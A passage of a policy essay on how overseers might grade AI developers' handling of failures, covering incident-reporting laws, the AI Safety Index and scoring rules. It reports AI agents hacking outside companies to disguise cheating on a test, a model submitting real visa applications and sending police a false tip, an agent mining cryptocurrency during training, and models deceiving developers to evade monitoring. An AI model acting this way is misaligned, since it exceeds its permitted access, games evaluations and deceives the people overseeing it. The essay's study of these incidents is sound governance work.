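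This advantage applies only to failures that the developer admits to. If Birch hides a failure, neither the count nor the response grade will reflect it. But a count gives Birch a reason to hide every failure, while a response grade gives it a reason to hide mainly those it handled badly. Grading responses should therefore lead to more disclosure, but the failures that stay hidden may be the ones an overseer most needs to see.

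Counts are harder to fake when outsiders can compile them, as they can for serious robotaxi collisions. A robotaxi company could more easily mislead people about the cause of those collisions than about how many there were. Severity alone doesn't guarantee an accurate count. Somebody outside Honda presumably knew about each death or injury claim, but only Honda had all of them, and the regulator's total was wrong for eleven years.

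Independent databases can provide part of that protection for AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that governments support them as a check on what companies report. But these databases will still miss many incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered public posts on X about AI systems that appeared to scheme against their users, notes that many people never post about odd behaviour and that professional developers often can't share transcripts. Without the AI companies' internal data, nobody can estimate how many cases are missing.

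How easily a measure can be gamed depends more on who holds the evidence than on whether the measure covers failures or responses. A count of public collisions, a response time measured from the date of a researcher's report, and a hidden test for recurrence are fairly hard to fake. A developer's own detection dates and account of the cause are much easier to fake. Its own count of minor failures is probably the easiest, because the developer can lower it by putting less work into finding them.

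## What AI laws and ratings now ask about remediation

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own failures, so an overseer who wants to grade their responses usually needs a way to make them share it. Governments have begun to write rules for this. Most of the rules require developers only to report a failure, and a few require them to look for the cause. None of the rules in force clearly requires developers to show that their repair worked.

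Some developers were slow even to give notice of incidents when the duty to report was unclear. In 2026 OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). It has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked for comment.

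### The EU's rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That clause does not require developers to carry out the measures they report.

Article 73 is stricter. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or banks use to assess credit. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), after reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. But Mondaq reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

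According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

For general-purpose models, the details are in a code of practice. The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has declined to sign.

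The ninth commitment in that chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, sets out three stages of reporting.

| Report | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, the model's role, and what the developer has done or plans to do |
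| Updates | At least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident | Whatever the developer has learnt since |
| Final | 60 days after the developer resolves the incident | All of the above, a root cause analysis, and related patterns such as near misses |

These are the most thorough reporting duties any major AI developer has accepted. The root cause analysis can wait, so a developer doesn't have to guess at the cause within days, but it must record which facts it doesn't yet have. It must also keep its documentation for at least five years. The updates are dated, so the AI Office can compare them and see when a developer changed its explanation.

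The code is much weaker on speed and recurrence. The deadline for the first report runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face, so a first report would have been due by 25 July, even though responders had dismissed an alert about the same test in June. The code also sets no deadline for the repair. A developer that took 200 days to resolve a cybersecurity breach could meet every deadline by reporting it on day 5, sending six updates and filing its final report on day 260.

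Under the code's definition, a developer has resolved an incident once it has adopted measures to remedy the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the related risks. It doesn't have to wait to see whether the measures work. If similar incidents follow within the reporting period, the developer may add them to its report on the first one. This saves paperwork, but an overseer who counted reports would miss the repeat incidents.

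### Enforcement in Brussels

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to the EU market, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that the Office can also require developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission could therefore order a repair that the reporting rules don't require. Its capacity to judge the repair may be limited, because the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

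The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because it thought the information the two companies had volunteered was insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

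Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they are placed on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this a structural loophole because the models that escaped at OpenAI were in an internal test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future ones. The code applies to a model's whole life cycle, so its signatories have less room to rely on the loophole.

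It is also unclear whether a hack counts as a serious incident. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report on a later incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, although the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. As long as the threshold is vague, developers will largely decide which failures the regulator grades.

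### Three state laws

In the United States, the main reporting duties come from three state laws. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, give them 72 hours. The California and New York laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

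All three laws define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way. It must be one of the following:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, which leads to death or injury
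- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the list to the attack on Hugging Face. The first three kinds require more actual harm than the attack caused. That leaves deception, which has three conditions. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information, although they may simply have used every means available. The second condition is probably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to meet, because an attack that injured nobody and cost little is far from a catastrophe.

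Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI's full report. The independent reviewers later found that the agents attacked mainly to pass off their cheating as honest work. That finding strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive but doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe rose. California officials have said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold. According to Fischer and Presta, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met it by the end of November.

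The definition also gets the order of events wrong, because a developer often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or what that implies about catastrophic risk. It needs at least a provisional answer to know whether these laws require a report, so a developer that investigates badly may conclude that it has nothing to report.

Even when a law does apply, the report needs little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what policymakers would want to know about the Hugging Face attack, including:

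- how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and then to contain it
- whether it had seen similar incidents before
- how quickly it told the people affected
- how it would restart its tests safely

Answers to these questions would give an overseer much of what it needs to grade a developer's response to a failure, but none of the three laws clearly requires developers to provide them.

### Washington's demand for disclosure

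No federal law clearly requires AI companies to report unintended actions by their models. The White House became more demanding in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed several such incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one in which a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

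The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies to report their models' incidents immediately and repair any damage without delay, according to Hoefer. This is the only American instrument that explicitly requires a prompt remedy, but it has no clear basis in law. The task force had not yet designed the reporting process, and a few days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of that work.

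Whether a company acted "immediately" also depends on the date from which the delay is counted. In July another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police fairly soon after, in early October. The police counted from the tip itself and criticised a delay of about two months.

The day after the task force's meeting, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications would therefore probably qualify, although they fall far below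 the threshold in the state laws. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent, because those have a different cause.

The practices cover most of remediation. Under them, a developer should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. It can also share near misses with the three agencies. But strengthening controls is different from testing whether they work, as OpenAI's first repair in July showed.

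Congress may eventually require some of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill combines incident reporting with independent evaluation. It had evidently not become law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal statute clearly required reports.

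### The AI Safety Index

Ratings can cover failures that fall below a legal threshold. The best-known rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Two indicators deal directly with incidents.

The first, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", was new in the summer 2026 edition. For each company, it lists serious publicly reported incidents and describes the response. Some entries include evidence of whether the response worked. After Grok produced sexualised images of real people, xAI first blamed users, then announced technical measures on 15 January. Investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. The entry on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows why speed and openness need separate grades. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the company had left a database of over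 a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone. DeepSeek secured it within about half an hour of Wiz's first message but never replied.

The second indicator, "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications", covers what companies promise and what they have reported. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute found no framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. By summer 2026 Anthropic had published one, with a designated incident commander and a commitment to meet legal deadlines. It refers to California and EU laws, which probably prompted it. OpenAI's entry lists no written requirement to notify any outside body, although the company had signed an EU code that contains one.

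Neither indicator gets a score of its own. Seven experts read the evidence, and those assigned to a domain give each company a letter grade for the whole domain, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The Institute averages their grades and then averages the domains. If reviewers weighted all indicators in a domain equally, the two on incidents would make up about 3.5% of the overall score:

(1/9 × 1/6) + (1/10 × 1/6) ≈ 0.035

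A company that rose from an F to an A on both indicators would gain about 0.14 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. For comparison, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points. The Index therefore gives companies only a slight incentive to respond better, unless reviewers give this much more weight than the other indicators. xAI got an F for the domain that includes the first indicator, but that grade also reflects safety benchmarks, privacy and military work, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much the response to the images affected it.

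The Index has no figures for how long fixes take or how often failures recur, and the Institute acknowledges it can't verify what companies tell it. The Institute depends on journalists and researchers to discover that a repair has failed, as they did with Grok. The summer edition used evidence only through 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect OpenAI's or Anthropic's later disclosures about agents that broke into other companies' systems.

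### What GovAI would add

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published a set of proposals in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover models during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
- make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible
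- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours for candid, early reports
- require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons

The last recommendation comes closer than anything else in these instruments to addressing whether a failure will return. But a developer can carry out a plan in full and still have chosen the wrong remedy. Waymo, for example, updated all its cars in June 2026, but by October they were driving into closed freeway lanes again. A follow-up would need to confirm that the developer made the change and also include a later test or a count of new failures.

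The first objection is the workload. If AI resembles the hospitals in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm, adding near misses would multiply the number of reports by more than five, and an office with a few dozen evaluators couldn't read them all carefully. Arnold and Llerena suggest a sensible compromise, in which developers would have to report only the most severe incidents rapidly and could describe the others in periodic summaries. If an urgent report would interfere with containment, a simple notice would be enough until the incident was over.

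Companies also worry that reports will expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Arnold and Llerena propose clear confidentiality rules and would let companies submit anonymous, combined reports. These would help a government see which kinds of failure are becoming common, but an overseer couldn't use them to grade a particular developer. Overly strict confidentiality rules can also stop a state agency from passing what it learns to the federal officials most able to act.

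Legal exposure is the hardest problem. A frank report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that all of this would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

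A safe harbour could stop a plaintiff from using a developer's report of a failure as evidence, or it could cancel the penalty for the failure itself. In American states, sweeping immunity for environmental self-audits was associated with more pollution, which is a reason to protect the report but leave the developer responsible for the failure. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is also wise, because a government can cancel a pilot if developers become careless.

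### Which measures each instrument covers

| Instrument | Time to fix | Root cause | Recurrence | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Prompt report, no repair deadline | Not specified | Not covered | Regulator can demand information and impose fines |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (most from December 2027) | Deadlines for reports | Investigation required | Corrective action required | Must report serious incidents |
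| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Deadlines for reports, no repair deadline | Analysis required | Related patterns only | Must state what it doesn't know |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Deadlines for notice only | Not required | Not covered | Brief notice of a narrow class of incidents |
| White House demand | Immediate disclosure and quick remedy | Not specified | Not specified | Disclosure, with no clear legal force |
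| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Reconstruction of events | Analysis recommended | Stronger controls before restart | Tamper-resistant logs |
| AI Safety Index | Described in some cases, not scored | Described in some cases, not scored | Described in some cases, not scored | Part of two indicators, with no separate score |
| GovAI's proposals | Early reporting encouraged | Independent investigation of serious cases | Follow-up on promised fixes | Preserved data and safe harbours |

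## How much weight the response should carry

No current law or rating specifies how much a good response should count relative to the failure it addresses. A single fixed weight would be wrong, because a developer can undo some failures almost completely and others not at all.

### Harm that no response can undo

In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured nearly thirty in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to news reports that the Future of Life Institute collected, twelve OpenAI employees had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack but didn't tell the police, and the attacker opened another account. The company said at first that the account hadn't met its threshold for a credible or imminent plan. It later apologised, made its criteria for contacting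 the police more flexible and promised Canadian police a direct contact.

Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. The changes may save lives, and an overseer could reasonably give OpenAI credit for them. But they did nothing for the eight people who had died, so that credit shouldn't cancel any marks OpenAI lost for its earlier decision.

A response deserves reward mainly because it prevents or undoes harm, so its weight should depend on how much harm it can prevent or undo. Each of these hypothetical failures would harm 60 people if the developer did nothing.

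| Failure | What a good response can do | Share of harm prevented or undone |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot overcharges 60 customers | Refund them all | 100% |
| A chatbot causes one lasting injury a day for 60 days | Remove the cause after three days | 95% |
| An AI agent cuts a town's power overnight, and 60 people on home ventilators die | Nothing for those 60 people | 0% |

That share is a reasonable upper limit on the weight of the response. The right weight will usually be lower, because a refund doesn't give customers back the time they spent complaining, and too much credit for the response would weaken the incentive to prevent failures.

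After the power cut, the developer must still find the cause, because the next town is at risk. That risk justifies requiring the repair and penalising a developer that doesn't make it, but not letting the repair offset 60 deaths.

Very severe harms also exceed what a developer can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. They take too little care and engage in risky activities too often (Shavell, 2005). Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. It therefore has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

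A discount for a good response would achieve nothing with this developer, because 40% off a $200 billion bill leaves $120 billion, which would still bankrupt it. Insurance could cover part of the bill, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could feasibly cover about $20 billion, and that no commercial insurer can cover a risk to humanity's existence. An overseer therefore has to examine how the developer prevents failures before anything goes wrong.

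The worst harms may leave no second chance either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, points out that people developed their attitudes to risk by trial and error, through repeated disasters such as wars and epidemics. A good response grade suggests that a developer learns from its failures, but that matters much less if the first failure leaves no chance to apply the lesson. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the aviation, drug and nuclear industries test extensively because their failures can be severe and irreversible.

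### Near misses of a catastrophe

Supporters of response grades can reply that the response is most revealing after a near-catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody could compensate the victims. He proposes punitive damages in smaller cases, so that developers face some of that liability in advance. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that reveals its misalignment without causing a catastrophe. Its developer would probably reprogram it or shut it down. A system that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control.

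The reply is right and consistent with the upper limit in the table. After a near miss, nearly all of the possible harm still lies ahead, so a good response could prevent nearly all of it. The response should carry less weight the more harm the failure has already done. If a failure only threatened a catastrophe, the overseer should examine the response more closely than usual.

An agent called ROME is a mild example. According to the Future of Life Institute, it began using Alibaba's computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to. The company's firewall caught this before the research team did. The loss was presumably small, and the researchers described the episode in a paper. A grader could learn a lot from whether the team can now detect such behaviour itself.

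Weil acknowledges that liability for small incidents can deter a large one only if the large incident tends to come with smaller, likelier ones. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that companies might eliminate the small incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that it may be hard to find smaller harms that are related to the catastrophic ones, and that punitive damages for the smaller harms would send developers a "very oblique and noisy signal". A grader should therefore check whether the developer removed the danger or only the visible sign of it. For example, Alibaba would deserve little credit if it had trained ROME to stop mining cryptocurrency but left it able to take over computers.

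Punishing near misses also gives developers a reason to hide them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes two alternatives. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and international banking rules treat near misses as data for managing risk. The best compromise for AI is probably to investigate promptly reported near misses without blame and save severe penalties for concealed ones.

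### Three ways to combine the scores

Alder had twelve small failures in a year and handled them well, while Birch had three and handled them badly. A third supplier, Cedar, had only one failure. Its chatbot told a mother that two medicines were safe to take together, and her son died. Cedar switched the chatbot off within ten minutes, warned every pharmacy, confirmed the cause by experiment and let outsiders check its account. An overseer scores each developer out of 100.

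| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Response | 90 | 20 | 95 |

The overseer could combine the two scores in a weighted sum. It could also cap the grade at 30 if any failure causes a death. Or it could publish the two scores separately.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, response 25% | 52.5 | 65 | 61.25 | Birch, Cedar, Alder |
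| Weighted sum, response 50% | 65 | 50 | 72.5 | Cedar, Alder, Birch |
| Gate, response 25% | 52.5 | 65 | 30 | Birch, Alder, Cedar |
| Gate, response 50% | 65 | 50 | 30 | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| Two-part report | 40 and 90 | 80 and 20 | 50 and 95 | No overall ranking |

Any of the three can come first, depending on the weights. With a weighted sum, Cedar beats Birch once the response carries more than about 29% of the total. Marking Cedar down harder for the death doesn't solve the problem, because its excellent response makes up for almost any failure. Even with 10 out of 100 for prevention, Cedar would beat Birch by 52.5 to 50 under equal weights.

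#### Gates

Car-safety ratings use gates for this reason. The *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) of Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars, scores four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The last stage is the equivalent of a response, and covers information for rescuers, automatic emergency calls and how easily rescuers can get people out. Once a transition period ends, a car will need at least 80% in every stage for five stars. A car can use up to five spare points from one of the first three stages to make up a shortfall in a neighbouring one, but it can't use spare post-crash points to make up a shortfall in crash protection.

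Euro NCAP also has "backstops", which work like the cap on Cedar. A car that qualifies for five stars gets only four if it has a particularly poor test result for any one part of the body. Global NCAP (2025), a related organisation, removes all the points for a crash test in some cases where the risk of injury is unacceptably high.

A minimum score for each stage would not affect Cedar the way a cap would. If the overseer graded each developer by its lower score, Cedar would still come first with 50, ahead of Alder with 40 and Birch with 20. Cedar comes last only if the overseer applies a cap triggered by the death itself.

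Gates, however, can fail to distinguish between developers. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index averages each company's grades across six domains, and three of the nine companies fail. If it used each company's lowest domain grade instead, six would fail, while Anthropic would fall from C+ to D+, OpenAI from C to D+ and Google DeepMind from C to D.

A gate can also miss a serious weakness inside a broad category. The BMW iX3 won five stars in 2026 with 86% for crash protection, according to the Luxembourg motoring magazine Autotouring, although it scored only 17% for protecting pedestrians' and cyclists' pelvises. Good results elsewhere in the same stage made up for the low score. An AI overseer should therefore attach its gate to specific outcomes, such as a death, rather than to an average for "safety".

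The most serious problem is that a cap may remove the incentive to respond well. If Cedar will get 30 whatever it does, warning the pharmacies won't raise its grade. The overseer can avoid this by basing the cap's length on the response. Cedar's cap might last two years after a good response and five after a bad one.

#### Separate grades

A two-part report preserves the incentive to respond well because Cedar gets its 95 for response no matter how low its prevention score is. England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, used to give each state school a single headline grade. The government abolished these grades in September 2024 to give parents a picture "well beyond a single word", according to its education blog, The Education Hub (2024).

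AOL's *Ofsted single-word school ratings to be scrapped immediately* reports that Damian Hinds, the opposition's education spokesman, objected that the headline grade was "a vital indicator for parents". He had a point, since busy readers want an answer. The OECD accepts that composite indexes are easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but warns that people often misinterpret them because their methods are unclear. Without an official total, pharmacies choosing a chatbot would have to decide for themselves how much each score matters. That is reasonable, because a pharmacy whose staff check every answer can tolerate more failures than one that lets customers use the chatbot alone.

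But a two-part report doesn't deal with irreversible harm by itself. Cedar scores higher than Alder on both parts, so anyone comparing the numbers would choose Cedar, even though its chatbot contributed to a death. Ofsted's new reports handle a similar problem by keeping one pass-or-fail judgement. Inspectors judge whether a school meets the standard for safeguarding (protecting children from harm), and a "not met" puts the school in a category of concern, according to Third Space Learning's *Ofsted Inspection Framework*.

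An AI overseer should likewise publish separate scores for prevention and response, and cap the prevention score after a grave failure. Cedar's report would then show 30 for prevention, with a note about the death, and 95 for response.

A regulator also needs a rule for acting on these scores. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts reactors into five columns using inspectors' findings and nearly two dozen performance indicators, and reactors in higher columns get closer oversight, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024). In every inspection, the commission's staff also consider how well the plant identifies and resolves problems, because this can affect every other area of safety. An AI regulator could use the prevention score to decide how closely to supervise a developer, and the response score to decide how soon to relax that supervision.

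### Two or three serious incidents a year

Cedar's score of 95 is based on a single incident, and most developers will have only a few serious ones a year. The AI Safety Index lists one or two for most companies. With so few cases, a response score mostly reflects luck.

Suppose an overseer marks each response as good or poor, and a developer handles two of its three incidents well, for a score of 67%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run success rates that are reasonably consistent with that record.

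| Incidents | Handled well | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9% to 99% |
| 9 | 6 | 30% to 93% |
| 30 | 20 | 47% to 83% |
| 300 | 200 | 61% to 72% |

Three incidents are too few to show whether a developer is excellent or terrible at handling them. Suppose one developer handles 80% of incidents well in the long run and another only 50%. If each has three incidents in a year, the worse developer will do at least as well as the better one about 35% of the time. Combining three years of records helps a little, but by then the developer may have new staff and completely different models.

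A statistical adjustment can show how fragile a ranking is. The researchers who compared Swiss hospitals pulled the estimates for those with few cases towards the average, and an AI overseer could do something similar:

adjusted score = average + *n* ÷ (*n* + 10) × (own score − average)

Here *n* is the number of incidents, and the 10 means a developer needs ten incidents before its own record counts as much as the average. If the average response score is 60, Alder's 90 falls to 76 and Cedar's 95 falls to 63, while Birch's 20 rises to 51. With equal weights and no gate, the totals become 65 for Birch, 58 for Alder and 57 for Cedar, which reverses the earlier ranking.

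The adjustment would be a poor basis for a published grade because it rewards Birch for having few *known* failures. An overseer should use it to check whether a ranking depends on a handful of cases, and then look for more evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) expects AI incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. That would eventually provide more data, but an overseer shouldn't wait for it when three better sources are available.

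*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating near misses as data about the health of the whole system around a model, and making them easy to report. However, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI. Developers also choose which near misses to report, so the overseer would need access to their logs to see the rest.

Drills are harder for a developer to cherry-pick. An NRC document describes an indicator that counts how often a nuclear plant's emergency teams missed an objective in drills over the previous eight quarters. The objectives include monitoring conditions at the plant and improvising a repair when the written procedures don't work. A plant gets the best rating, green, if its teams missed no more than one. The AI Safety Index's survey covers whether companies have run a live emergency drill in the past year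 and tested whether they can restore an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours.

An overseer could plant a fault in a test copy of Alder's chatbot, send in a pharmacist's complaint without warning, and time Alder's response. Giving Birch and Cedar the same fault would make the comparison much fairer than one based on real incidents. But a drill can't show whether a developer would tell the truth when facing a lawsuit.

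Audits of minor failures can supply the most cases. Three serious incidents, five near misses, four drills and 18 randomly chosen minor failures make 30 cases, enough to narrow the interval from 90 percentage points to 36. This assumes that developers who handle minor failures well also handle serious ones well, which nobody has shown for AI. The overseer should therefore list the serious incidents separately, and investigate if a developer handled the minor failures well but the serious incidents badly.

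### Fairness between developers

**Large and small developers.** A large company can pay for experiments, outside reviewers and a well-written report, while a company with three engineers may struggle to produce a timeline of the failure. The AI Safety Index applies the same standards to companies of every size, and an overseer should do the same for anything that affects users' safety. Any developer can also afford much of a good response, such as switching off a feature, phoning the people affected, keeping its logs and admitting what it doesn't know.

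An overseer can reduce the advantage of richer developers by asking every developer to fill in the same short form and giving no marks for length or presentation. For expensive work, such as rerunning a model thousands of times, it could lend small developers an investigator from a shared pool. But it shouldn't relax its prevention standards for small developers. By Shavell's reasoning, a small developer has fewer assets to lose, so the threat of paying for a disaster gives it less reason to be careful.

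Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When the April 2025 update to GPT-4o proved sycophantic, OpenAI could restore the previous version. But it has no reliable way to withdraw existing copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. It could publish a better version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open-weight developers can't guarantee that users will adopt updates.

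Marking these developers down for failing to do the impossible would be unfair, but the grade shouldn't ignore the extra risk. Suppose a fix prevents 57 of 60 injuries if every user gets it. If only 60% of the people who downloaded the model install the fix, it prevents about 34. The upper limit on the weight of the response then falls from 95% to 57%, so prevention should count for more.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a dangerous ability should trigger precautions at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Their argument carries some weight because Z.ai, which develops open-weight models, co-wrote the framework and would have to meet the stricter standard.

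An overseer can still grade what these developers control. Casper and colleagues recommend giving people partial access first, so the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before full release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that developers prepare a playbook for such staged releases as their models become more capable. After a failure, an overseer could check how quickly the developer warned known users, whether it published a corrected version, and how hard it tried to find out who had installed the model.

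The overseer must also decide who is responsible for the failure. Tse and colleagues warn that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it further on ordinary data. The developer is responsible if the original model fails in the same way, but shares responsibility with whoever modified the model if only the modified copy fails. Openness helps here because outside investigators can run the original model themselves and test the developer's explanation without asking for access.

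If a developer has no known failures, an overseer should record its response as "not yet graded" and base any overall decision on prevention alone. Full marks for response would reward a developer for not looking for failures, zero would punish one that had prevented them all, and the average would be a guess. The overseer should also run a drill and plant a few harmless faults in the developer's test system to see whether staff notice them. If they do, the clean record is more believable, but if they miss most of them, the developer has probably had failures that it doesn't know about.
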